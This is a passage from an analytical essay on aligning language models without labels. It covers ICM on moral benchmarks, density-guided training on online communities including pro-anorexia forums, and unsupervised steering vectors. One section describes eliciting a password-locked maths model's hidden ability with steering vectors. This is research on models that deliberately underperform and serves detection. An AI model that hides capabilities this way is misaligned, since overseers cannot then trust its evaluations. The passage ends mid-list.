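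### Who wrote the right answers

All these percentages measure agreement with reference answers. Norm Bank's yes-or-no statements come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb that crowd workers wrote for specific situations. The situations came from two Reddit forums (one for asking whether you behaved badly and one for confessions), a set of short stories, and the American advice column Dear Abby.

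A rule of thumb consists of a judgment and an action, as in "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Jiang and colleagues reversed the judgments semi-automatically, turning this rule into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The original is labeled true and the reversal false, so the task is to distinguish sentences people wrote from sentences a program altered. The label doesn't record how many people would accept the rule. In one pair, turning down trips that one doesn't want to go on is either "okay" or "wrong", and the benchmark doesn't allow the answer that it depends on who is asking.

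In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the people who provided the labels as mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

The way the statements were produced also matters for how ICM works. The collection has 477,514 yes-or-no statements. If Alizadeh and colleagues drew 2,024 of them one by one at random, the expected number of complete pairs in the sample is

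2,024 × 2,023 / (2 × 477,513) ≈ 4.3.

With only about four pairs, the rule of opposites would settle four of the 2,024 labels, leaving about 2²⁰²⁰ of the 2²⁰²⁴ possible labellings. The choice among them would then depend almost entirely on the model's own expectations. Perhaps the researchers sampled whole pairs instead. They explain the consistency rule only in general terms and don't say which moral statements they treated as contradictory. This detail would be useful because a consistency rule had already leaked benchmark labels into ICM's results on TruthfulQA.

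For ETHICS, English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom wrote the short scenarios, and other workers judged them. An item stayed in the benchmark if at least four of five people agreed. Longer stories came from Reddit and needed 95% of the votes to agree. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* deliberately avoids divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

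A short calculation gives an idea of what the four-of-five rule does. Suppose that five people, drawn at random, judge whether an action is wrong:

| People who would call it wrong | Chance that the item stays in | Chance that it stays in with the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | – |
| 60% | 42% | 9% |
| 70% | 56% | 3% |
| 90% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The rule favours questions on which nearly everyone agrees, but it also lets some contested ones through and gives them a definite answer. Among the questions it keeps on which 60% of people agree, about one in five is given the answer that most people reject. There are probably few contested questions, since the writers avoided divisive topics.

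Annotators in India later relabelled some of the items and agreed with the original answers 93.9% of the time. That is some evidence that the answers aren't peculiar to English-speaking countries. However, these items had already passed a test of agreement, so the figure probably overstates how much the two groups agree about morality in general.

An accuracy of 86% therefore means that a model usually gives the same answer as such workers on questions where they mostly agreed. This ability would be useful for predicting how an American reader will react to a story. Calling the score accuracy about morality assumes that these workers were right.

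*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi project, argues that even a diverse and representative Norm Bank would be suited only to descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe, where conflicting judgments are expected. A model that issues judgments has to return one of them, and the reply argues that doing so unavoidably creates and reinforces norms. Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, insist that their aim is strictly descriptive and that a prescriptive conclusion would need further arguments.

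In their last experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues moved from description to prescription. They used ICM to label 4,000 of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a Mistral-based reward model on those labels, and used it to label the rest. A final reward model trained on all the labels reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a version trained on human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

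The assistant trained without human labels won 71.7% of its direct comparisons with the other assistant, a surprisingly large margin given that its reward model was no better. The researchers don't say who or what judged the comparisons. If the judge was the reward model that trained the winner, the result would be unremarkable.

### What each question asks

The prompts for ETHICS end with different claims for different moral theories, and each claim takes something for granted:

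| Part of ETHICS | Claim that the model labels | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | "What I did was clearly wrong" | Doubtful cases count as "False" |
| Deontology | "This Response is a reasonable exemption" | There is a duty, and only the excuse is in question |
| Justice | "This Statement is a reasonable justification" | People can deserve things |
| Utilitarian | "Statement A is more pleasant than Statement B" | Pleasantness is what to compare |

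In one of the deontology items, somebody who should be preparing for a meeting replies that they are not in the mood. This is not a "reasonable exemption", so the label is "False". If the claim were instead that an afternoon off is more pleasant than preparing for a meeting, the label would probably be "True". The same model could consistently give both labels because they answer different questions. Neither label settles what the person should do, because that depends on whether duty or pleasure counts for more. Here the template fixes that choice before the search begins.

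*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that choosing an ethical theory is a value-laden decision, even when the choice is implicit. Leaving a theory out is also a choice, and Alizadeh and colleagues left out the fifth part of ETHICS, which covers virtue ethics and asks about a person's character instead of their actions. The survey reports that several researchers consider virtue ethics an under-represented but robust basis for alignment.

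The wording may also explain the poor results on the utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute these results to the complexity of moral reasoning about outcomes, which requires weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. Utilitarians judge an action by everyone's well-being, but the questions only require judging which of two experiences a typical American would rank as more pleasant for one person.

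The prompt also switches criteria, from which statement is "more useful" in the opening question to which is "more pleasant" in the claim the model has to label. In the example, a younger brother either giggles through a game of hide and seek or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The nap seems more useful and the giggling more pleasant, so a model could lose points for judging usefulness instead of pleasantness.

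A result from the Delphi project supports this explanation. After training on only 100 labelled examples, T5, an older model with 11 billion parameters, ranked 82.8% of utilitarian pairs correctly but answered only 69.9% of commonsense questions correctly. Chance is 50% for both. The commonsense test probably included some long and difficult stories, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the utilitarian pairs can't be especially hard for language models in general. The labelled examples demonstrated to T5 what the comparison is supposed to mean, and ICM has no such demonstration.

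### Human rights and the word "should"

The rights benchmark has two versions. One describes the current world ("women have the right to equal pay"), and the other describes an ideal world ("women should have the right to equal pay"). Unusually, a single word, "should", makes the claim normative.

In both forms of the test, Jiang and colleagues assumed that everybody should have every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted any disagreement as evidence of bias. Most people would accept this as a moral standard, but it works less well for statements about the current world. The benchmark requires a model to agree that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, and to deny that they "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". A model that answers from news reports would be marked wrong on both. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a tension between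 the world as it is and an ideal one, and Delphi's errors were indeed concentrated on poor people and on people from regions in conflict.

All the models made fewer errors when the statement contained "should". Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias. This may be true, but the ideal-world form is also easier because the correct answer is always "True". Seven of the 38 rights concern abuses, such as slavery and torture. In the current-world form, the benchmark's answer for these seven is "False", so a model that always answers "True" gets 7 of the 38 statements (18.4%) wrong. The ideal-world form adds "not" to the seven ("should not be held in slavery"), so the same model would get a perfect score even if it couldn't tell what a right is.

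ICM might reduce the errors in a similarly mechanical way. Each right appears in 213 nearly identical statements. Suppose the base model labels "have the right to own property" as "True" for 188 identities and "False" for the other 25, an error rate of about 12%. When the prompt contains many statements about owning property labeled "True", the model will predict "True" for the remaining identities as well, so mutual predictability rises if the search changes the 25 "False" labels to "True". All groups are then treated equally, which is what the test rewards. But if the base model had started with "False" for most identities, the same process would have denied the right to everyone.

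Nobody has checked whether this accounts for the drop to 4.1%. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, so the pull, if it exists, is weaker for some groups. Delphi, which was trained on human labels, including a set about social bias, made errors on only 1.3% of the current-world statements and 0.2% of the ideal-world ones.

### Latent moral reasoning and simpler explanations

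Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have "latent moral reasoning capacities" that ICM can activate. The results give this some support, since accuracy rose without any moral labels in models from three developers. ICM had failed on the invented preference for poems about the sun because the base model had no such concept, so its success here suggests that base models have some concept close to what people call wrong or rude.

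The further claim that a model is reasoning is harder to defend, because the tests only score verdicts, and a model can reach the right verdict without weighing any considerations. On ETHICS, a model could get almost every question right by estimating what most English-speaking people would say, and pretraining gives models plenty of practice at that.

The models' training data may also include the benchmark material. Both benchmarks are older than the models, and the Reddit threads and advice columns behind many of the items are older still, so the data may contain the stories along with readers' verdicts, or even the benchmark answers. This could explain Mistral's 96% score on commonsense morality. The score is higher than the 93.9% agreement between the Indian annotators and the original ones, although the two figures come from different sets of items. Either a fairly small model has learned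 the norms of English-speaking crowd workers better than people in India know them, or it got the answers some other way.

A third possibility is that the wording alone reveals which sentences are wrong. "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" is an odd sentence because people rarely use "polite" to describe letting others down. A model could reject it because the combination of words is unusual, without judging how employees should behave.

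Finally, some of the gain may come only from learning the answer format. On other benchmarks, a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed more than half of the gap that ICM closes, and nearly all of it for judgments of helpfulness. Alizadeh and colleagues did not include this control. Their base models started close to chance on several tests, as one would expect if the models hadn't understood what kind of answer to give.

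These explanations don't exclude one another, and the published accuracies are compatible with any mixture of them.

### Cases on which the explanations disagree

Three of the explanations would be fairly cheap to test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the format | Put randomly labelled examples in the prompt | Accuracy close to ICM's |
| Benchmark text in the training data | Write new scenarios after the models' training has ended | Much lower accuracy |
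| Easy wording | Replace the reversed rules with rules that some people hold and most reject | Much lower accuracy |

Separating common opinion from moral reasoning requires questions on which people disagree, and the benchmarks contain hardly any. Cultural differences could supply some. Jiang and colleagues note that Delphi outputs "normal" for eating with the left hand even when the prompt places the meal in India, where many people find it offensive. A researcher could collect actions that most people in one country accept and most people in another reject, then run ICM on them twice, once with the country in the prompt and once without. The earlier experiments with personas suggest that naming a country would change the labels. The labels without a country are more interesting because they would show whose customs the model applies by default.

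Benchmarks in other languages are of limited help. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modeled on ETHICS, also leaves out examples on which the judges were split. Good scores on both would mean that a model knows what is uncontroversial in each place. A sharper test would need actions that most people judge wrong in one place and acceptable in the other.

Jiang and colleagues mention lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people. Suppose ICM labelled a few hundred such conflicts. If the labels followed opinion polls from case to case, even where the polls fit no single principle, the target would be common opinion. If the labels consistently put honesty above kindness, the target would be closer to a moral theory, though one that came from the pretraining text and that nobody had chosen.

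If a model is reasoning about morality, its verdicts should also change when the morally relevant facts do. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which small additions change the judgment: killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong again. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, and GPT-3 at most 75.4%. Running ICM on such sets would show whether its labels change with the morally relevant detail or stay at the default for "killing a bear". A good result would rule out the crudest word associations, but not a detailed knowledge of opinion, since Delphi learned its answers by imitating people.

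The best material may already be in ETHICS, which includes about 1,000 additional cases on which the verdicts were split. These cases have no reference answers, so nobody can compute accuracy on them. A model that predicts opinion well should give "True" and "False" about equal probability for each case. ICM still has to assign one of the two labels, and its score is higher when the labels form a predictable pattern. If a pattern emerged, a researcher could read the two groups and try to describe what separates them, such as loyalty to family, respect for rules, or sympathy with the narrator.

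## Density-guided alignment: treating what is typical as what is preferred

Moral benchmarks get their answers from crowd workers paid to judge scenarios. Online communities also leave a record of their norms, without being asked, when members upvote some replies and ignore others and moderators delete what breaks the rules. In March 2026, Gerard and Volkova proposed density-guided response optimization (DGRO), which trains a language model on this record. Its main assumption is that the replies a community accepts have similar meanings, so members would probably prefer a new reply that resembles many accepted ones.

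The method is meant for communities that cannot easily produce labels. Some have no money for annotation. In others, annotating could itself do harm, for example if people with eating disorders had to compare distressing messages.

### From crowded regions to training pairs

DGRO uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The procedure has five steps:

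1. Encode the community's past conversations and the replies to them.
2. For a new conversation, find the 150 past conversations most similar to it.
3. Estimate how densely the replies from those conversations lie around each candidate reply.
4. Label the candidate in the denser region "preferred" and the other one "rejected".
5. Train the language model on many such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

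Step 3 is a kernel density estimate. With the common Gaussian kernel, and without a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the density around a candidate y is

d(y) = (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−‖e(y) − e(yᵢ)‖² / 2h²).

Here e(y) is the candidate's vector, y₁ to y_k are the past replies, and h is the bandwidth, which sets how far each past reply's influence extends. A past reply contributes 1 if its vector equals the candidate's and almost nothing if it is several bandwidths away.

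Suppose somebody on a baking forum asks why their bread is dense and pale. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each reply be a point on a line and let h be 1. Four past replies, at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, recommend letting the dough rise longer. A fifth, at 6.0, blames a cold oven. Of two candidate replies, the common one, at 2.0, recommends a longer rise, and the unusual one, at 5.0, suggests checking the oven with a thermometer. Suppose the oven really is the problem.

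| Past reply | Contribution to the common candidate | Contribution to the unusual candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.607 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5 | 0.882 | 0.002 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.011 |
| 2.5 | 0.882 | 0.044 |
| 6.0 | 0.0003 | 0.607 |
| Density (average) | 0.674 | 0.133 |

The formula scores the common reply five times as high as the other, regardless of whether the advice works, and training makes the model more likely to recommend a longer rise.

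This version of the formula doesn't use votes either. If the reply about the cold oven had been very popular and counted ten times, the unusual candidate would win, 0.437 to 0.241. Whether to count replies or votes is therefore a choice about the target. In their main test, Gerard and Volkova estimated density without using votes.

### Seven Reddit communities

That test required communities whose preferences were already known, so it used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains pairs of replies to the same Reddit post. In each pair, the preferred reply has the higher score even though its author posted it later. The order matters because early replies get more attention, so a high score for an early reply may only reflect its visibility.

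Gerard and Volkova encoded all the replies in the training data, then checked how often the higher-density reply in a new pair was also preferred. The table gives accuracies in percent. "Global density" compares a candidate with 1,000 random replies from the community instead of replies from similar conversations. The supervised model learned from human preferences.

| Community | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
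|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| Baking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| Cooking | 51 | 57 | 72 |
| History | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| Change My View | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| Social science | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| Science fiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |

Local density averages 64%, compared with 72% for the supervised model and 57% for global density. It therefore gets a little under two thirds of the supervised model's advantage over guessing, a good result for a method that uses no votes. The gap varies a lot between communities, from 2 points for history to 16 for social science.

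A simpler comparison method did little better than chance. It looked up the 150 most similar conversations and predicted the majority label among them. Gerard and Volkova conclude that finding similar examples is not enough and that the distribution of replies matters. However, the labels in this dataset only record whether the first or second reply in a pair won, and its creators randomised the order. If the comparison method used those labels directly, it could not have done much better than chance, so its failure is weak evidence about density.

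Accuracy was higher when the ratio between the two replies' scores was larger. Gerard and Volkova interpret a larger ratio as stronger agreement among members. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.48 across all seven communities. When each community was analysed separately, the correlation was statistically significant in four and highest for science fiction, at 0.90. They argue that a fixed bias towards certain replies would not produce this pattern.

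This argument is weaker than it looks, because if voters like polite replies, a method that only measures politeness will also do best on the most lopsided votes. Those are the pairs in which the replies differ most in what voters like. The Stanford dataset's documentation says that strong preferences are generally easier to predict. It also warns that scores are public and that a high score attracts more upvotes, so a lopsided vote may partly reflect members following earlier votes.

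### Typical replies and accepted replies

The pool of replies used for the density estimate included both the preferred and the rejected reply from each training pair. Density in this test therefore measured how typical a reply was of the whole pool. It could not measure how close a reply was to the ones members had accepted, because the method had no information about which ones those were.

The dataset includes only replies with more upvotes than downvotes, so in a loose sense members had accepted even the "rejected" replies. The test shows that the more typical of two upvoted replies usually has the higher score. It doesn't show that replies a community truly rejects lie in sparse regions, since the dataset leaves out replies that members voted down.

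A direct test would build one density estimate from the preferred replies and another from the rejected ones. If both predicted the votes equally well, typicality would be the useful signal. If only the first did, acceptance would add something beyond typicality. Gerard and Volkova don't report such a comparison.

Typicality could predict votes for an innocent reason. Most replies on a baking forum try to answer the question, while jokes and asides go in all directions, so a reply in a crowded region is more likely to be relevant. But people may also simply like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it helps to explain why trained assistants give such uniform answers. They model a rater's reward for a response y to a prompt x as

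r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives to the response, and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters reward predictable text over and above its usefulness.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and compared the responses' ratings for overall helpfulness. They found an α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But if one of two equally correct answers is written more clearly, it may be both more helpful and easier to predict, so some of the measured bias may be a justified preference for clarity.

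Training on such ratings exaggerates the bias. *Verbalized Sampling* derives that the trained model's probabilities for equally useful responses are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose the base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With γ = 3, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, and the trained model tells the first joke 77% of the time.

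In ordinary preference training, raters' judgments of usefulness can outweigh the effect of typicality. DGRO's training pairs reflect only typicality, measured against the community's past replies instead of a base model's probabilities, so an excellent but unusual reply can't earn a high score for its quality.

Making a model less predictable wouldn't automatically improve it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) point out in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that people don't write the most probable text, but that text a model generates to be improbable is often defective. Typicality is useful for filtering out nonsense, but it is a poor way to choose among sensible replies.

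### Eating-disorder and conflict forums

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to four communities without preference labels. Three were eating-disorder communities, on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums. The fourth was a set of Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte (VK) that collect and discuss reports about an ongoing conflict. For each community, they trained Pythia, a small language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

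The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which language-model judges preferred DGRO's reply to that of each of three alternatives: an ordinary instruction-trained model, a model with examples from the community in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned to imitate the community's posts.

| Community | Against the ordinary model | Against examples in the prompt | Against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
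| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Conflict, VK | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The last column is the most informative because it compares DGRO with the imitating model, which learned from the same posts. DGRO wins there by only a small margin, which suggests that most of its advantage over the ordinary model comes from exposure to the community's language.

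For imitation on Reddit, the paper gives 58.8% in the text but 53.8% in the table. The text also gives p < 0.001, which fits only the higher figure, because 53.8% with the table's margin of error of 3.1 points would give a p-value of about 0.02. One of the two figures must be a mistake, but the table alone isn't enough to tell which.

Three commercial models compared the replies, each making every comparison three times with the replies in random order. They judged relevance, meaning fit with the conversation and the community's norms, and authenticity, meaning fit with the community's characteristic tone, framing and style. Both criteria come close to measuring whether a reply is typical, which is what DGRO trains for, and neither measures whether it would help someone recover from an eating disorder.

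To check the judges, Gerard and Volkova had three experts per community assess 200 examples in total by the same criteria. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' combined verdict matched the expert majority 78% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the judges can recognise an authentic reply, but the experts compared the model's replies with real ones, whereas the table compares models with each other.

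Such a check may miss some tendencies of model judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through their training and had each version compare short stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but hardly increased their preference for predictable stories when judging. The researchers estimate that this preference grew by at most about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

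Training made the judges more sensitive to length and to the order in which the stories appeared. Random ordering, as in the DGRO experiments, controls for order but not for length. Every judge reliably chose a story over the same words in scrambled order when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was "better", but none of the trained judges did so reliably when asked which was "more creative". A judge's competence with one criterion is therefore weak evidence of its competence with another, such as authenticity.

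### Whose typical reply

DGRO's target depends most on who posts. People who read without writing contribute nothing to the density, and neither do those who left because they disliked the tone. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the method may represent whoever holds power in a community rather than the community as a whole. Moderators also shape the data, because the replies they delete don't count toward the density.

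The evidence of acceptance is also indirect. It consists of replies and continued threads on the eating-disorder forums, and upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, but an angry argument can also produce a long thread.

The encoder determines which replies count as similar. A reply that encourages fasting and one that warns against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so an encoder may place them close together. Using either of two other encoders changed accuracy on the Reddit pairs by at most 2 percentage points, though equally accurate encoders may still give different results for individual replies.

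The number of neighbours determines which part of the community sets the standard. In the bread example, if the method used only the most similar past conversation and that were the one about the cold oven, the unusual reply would win. If it used all past conversations, members' habits in unrelated discussions would count too. As with mean subtraction in probes, somebody has to decide which group of examples defines "normal". Accuracy on Reddit changed by only a few points over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, but measuring this required the votes.

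### Learning from a community that may be harmful

Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024) show how much can depend on the choice of community in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*. They analysed 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image from October 2022 to March 2023, and compared them with posts on Reddit and TikTok. On Twitter, they found tightly connected groups that promoted anorexia and mostly shared one another's posts. Discussions on Reddit, which had banned forums promoting eating disorders in 2018, focused more on recovery and were better connected to other topics.

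Posts in the pro-anorexia groups expressed more sadness and fear than posts elsewhere, while the replies expressed more joy and love. Lerman and colleagues interpret this as emotional support, which helps keep members in a group even when the group harms them. A method that learns from replies and retweets would treat a warm response to a dangerous plan as acceptance. In such a group, the typical reply might encourage someone to keep losing weight, and a reply urging them to see a doctor might be as isolated as the one about the cold oven.

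That doesn't mean the DGRO models behave this way. Clinical experts helped Gerard and Volkova select the data, and in a published example the model gently encourages a user who is about to binge to pause and breathe. The comparison of platforms is also limited because Twitter and Reddit differ in more than their moderation, and Lerman and colleagues have no evidence that joining a pro-anorexia conversation causes or worsens an eating disorder. But if the same algorithm learned from Reddit before and after the ban, the company's decision could change the algorithm's target.

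Gerard and Volkova call DGRO a descriptive method and warn against treating it as a normative authority. They don't claim that it corrects harmful norms or that a community's norms are legitimate. Estimating the density is descriptive, and a researcher could use the estimate to study a forum without approving of its norms.

The distinction between description and prescription is harder to maintain once training begins. Step 4 relabels "more typical" as "preferred", and step 5 makes the model act on that label. The model can still serve as a description if it is used as a simulation, for instance to show moderators how newcomers are likely to be received. If it answers members' questions, the community's habits become the standard for its answers, just as the opinions in the Commonsense Norm Bank would for an assistant trained on them. Gerard and Volkova also present DGRO as a practical alternative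 for alignment, which is a prescriptive use.

The paper acknowledges that DGRO reproduces harmful norms and misinformation along with everything else, and that people could manipulate it through coordinated voting. It can also fail when no candidate resembles the community's replies. In one example, a forum member argues that copies of the weight-loss drug semaglutide from compounding pharmacies are not necessarily unsafe. The actual reply explains the risk of ingredients from unknown sources. Neither of the two machine-written candidates addresses the argument, but DGRO still has to mark one as preferred, and it selects a general definition of the keto diet.

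Gerard and Volkova recommend being open about how a community's data is used, offering ways to give feedback and opt out where feasible, monitoring for changes over time, and having human oversight where the stakes are high. For mental-health forums, they want those affected to be consulted before anyone deploys a model. They consider DGRO unsuitable for whole platforms, and say that small, polarised, rapidly changing or harmful communities still need human supervision.

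These conditions may exclude some of the communities in their experiments. Conflict forums are likely to be polarised, and their norms can change quickly. *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (2024) found that Russian and Ukrainian war bloggers on Telegram, another platform, used more hostile language about the other side after key events. A density estimate that combines several years of posts would average over such changes, and one from the weeks after an attack could make unusual hostility look normal.

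Gerard and Volkova suggest correcting harmful norms by filtering the data or adding safety measures afterwards. Both methods bring in an outside standard, and the filter needs as much scrutiny as the community. When Lerman and colleagues ran a toxicity detector on their data, it often flagged posts from Twitter users who opposed the pro-anorexia groups, because those users swore and insulted people. A developer who cleaned the data with this detector could remove the critics and leave the groups' polite encouragement.

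### Starting from a few labels

A small number of labels can supply the information about preferences that density lacks. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) ask members of a target group to compare up to 500 pairs of responses. They train a linear probe on a language model's activations to predict the choices, use it to label about 50,000 more pairs, and train the model on those pairs.

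The approach relies on the difference between the centroids of preferred and rejected responses, which some steering methods turn into a vector. Unlike a density estimate, a linear probe scores responses by how far they lie along a direction. In the bread example, a probe trained on a few labels that favour advice about ovens could rank the unusual reply first, even if hardly anyone had written one like it.

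The probe's accuracy depended mainly on the dataset. It was 58–62% on a collection of dialogues where human annotators agree only about 63% of the time, and 75–79% on another collection. When both methods had 500 labels, models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained directly on human labels in four of five cases. Direct training caught up once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In base models, the responses a group preferred and those it rejected had distinct centroids, but in versions already trained as assistants, the difference was much smaller or absent. They conclude that such assistants make poor judges for groups whose preferences differ from the mainstream. This is a reason for caution about DGRO's commercial judges, although the experiment used much smaller models.

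The few labels may not represent the group, though. If they come from a forum's most vocal members, the probe will apply those members' taste to the other 50,000 pairs.

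## Unsupervised steering: the largest effects, then a human choice

Unsupervised steering does roughly the opposite of density-guided alignment, which moves a model towards what is typical. It searches for changes that make a model behave as differently from usual as possible. In 2024, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner found that this search can produce coherent behaviours, such as step-by-step reasoning, without labels or a description of what to look for. A person or a judge model must then rank the behaviours by how useful or acceptable they are, because the search doesn't.

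### The objective and its settings

Mack and Turner add a steering vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer of the model and measure what happens at a later layer. Let Zᵢₜ(θ) be the later activation at token t of prompt i with steering, and Zᵢₜ(0) the same activation without it. The method looks for the vector that maximises

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. With one prompt, p = 2 and q = 1, this is the total squared distance that steering moves the later activations. An optimisation algorithm starts from a random vector and adjusts it in small steps until the sum stops rising.

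Suppose the later activations had only two coordinates, one for honesty and one for talk about video games. A vector that makes the model more honest might move them by (4, 0), and one that makes it less honest by (−4, 0). Both score 16, the squared distance moved. A vector that moves them by (0, 5), towards video games, scores 25 and ranks first. The objective measures only how far the activations move, regardless of whether the change is towards honesty, dishonesty or video games.

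The settings determine which large changes the search can find:

- The prompt limits the behaviours within reach. Mack and Turner often used just one, and an arithmetic problem gives the model different things to do from a request for advice.
- The two layers determine what counts as a change. The suggested defaults are to add the vector at layer 8 and measure its effect eight layers before the end. The hope is that layers in between plan the response, while the last ones only choose the words.
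- The length R sets the strength. Short vectors do little and long ones produce gibberish, so a researcher has to read the outputs to find a useful range.
- The exponent p determines how the method weighs changes at different tokens. Moving two tokens by 3 each scores 18 with p = 2, which beats moving a single token by 4, for a score of 16. With p = 4, the scores are 162 and 256, and the single large change wins.
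- The exponent q affects how much each prompt counts. With a single prompt, it doesn't change which vector is best, but it can make the search easier.
- The diversity rule determines what counts as a new vector. Mack and Turner usually required each one to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

### From 11% to 63%, and a locked maths model

In one experiment, Mack and Turner gave a small base model, Qwen-1.8B, problems that required multiplying two sums. The prompt contained a solved example that gave only the final answer, so the model also answered immediately and was right 11% of the time. They learned 32 vectors from one such prompt. Seven of them made the model work through the problem in steps, and one of these seven raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers.

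This is now mostly of historical interest, because developers train current models to reason in steps. But the experiment clearly separates the objective's role from the human's. The objective had no access to correct answers and presumably found step-by-step reasoning because writing out a calculation changes the activations a lot. Somebody had to mark the answers to learn that one vector reached 63%.

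Mack's later method, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, learns many vectors at once. It looks for pairs of directions, v at the early layer and u at the later one, such that adding v causes a change along u. If Δ(Rv) is the average change in the later activations, each pair earns

⟨u, Δ(Rv)⟩,

the size of the change along u, and the method subtracts a penalty for pairs that resemble each other. For any given v, the best u of length one points exactly along the change, and the score then equals ‖Δ(Rv)‖. The newer method therefore also rewards the size of an effect, with a more flexible rule for diversity.

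Mack tried it on a maths model that other researchers had trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65% of problems with the password and 3% without it. Mack learned 512 vectors from eight problems, tested them on 32 more, and kept the one that did best. With that vector, the model solved 23% of 100 further problems, which recovers (23 − 3)/(65 − 3) = 32% of the accuracy lost without the password.

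The last test was necessary because, with 512 candidates, some could score well by luck. Even if every vector had left the true accuracy at 3%, we would expect about eight of them to get at least four of the 32 problems right. The improvement on new problems is much too large to be luck. However, the label-free search only supplied the candidates. Somebody then used the correct answers to 32 problems to choose which one counted as the hidden ability.

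### Eight hundred ways to write code

The diversity rule assumes that perpendicular vectors do different things. According to *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that make a small chat model write code, even when the prompt is unrelated to programming. They started with one such vector and searched for others, perpendicular to it and to each other, that produced nearly the same activations at a later layer.

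One coding direction, rather than 800 separate features for code, could explain all these vectors, provided that the rest of each vector does little. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors are equally aligned with it, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. The additional vectors had a length of about 20, so each could have a component of about 0.7 along the coding direction. The original vector had a length of 7, so it would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component.

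The same geometry explains why the average of 20 of these vectors did not produce code, which was confusing at first. Averaging n perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length 20/√n. With eight vectors, that length is already down to about 7, where the individual vectors also stopped working. When Goldman-Wetzler scaled the averages back up, they produced code.

*Deep Causal Transcoding* treats the finding as a sign that many early directions feed into a smaller number of later ones. Someone making an inventory of a model's behaviours may therefore find few distinct ones in a long list of perpendicular vectors. Choosing a vector also becomes harder, because two vectors can have the same obvious effect but different side effects, and the size of the effect doesn't indicate which to use.

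### Who names the directions

A learned vector is an unnamed list of numbers. Mack and Turner read what the steered model wrote and gave the vectors names such as "Minecraft". In a later experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters, another researcher used a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for part of this work.

The researcher trained 20 sets of small changes to the model's weights, rewarding each set for making the output differ from the original model's while keeping the model confident enough to avoid gibberish. The judge compared the new outputs with the old ones and described the differences. For five of the 20 sets, a single steering vector could reproduce the effects well. One of those vectors made the model ask follow-up questions, another made it show more empathy, and a third made it preachier.

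A developer who reads the label "preachiness" will probably subtract the vector, because the word is a criticism. If the judge had called the same difference "moral concern", the developer might have added the vector. The texts would be the same in both cases, so the value judgment comes from the name and not from the search.

A name can also miss part of what a vector does. The judge described another vector as adding a third character to the conversation, but when the researcher subtracted that vector, the model wrote poetic, alliterative text. The researcher suspects that the vector combines two behaviours.

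Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, avoid training altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Have the model write 30 replies to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
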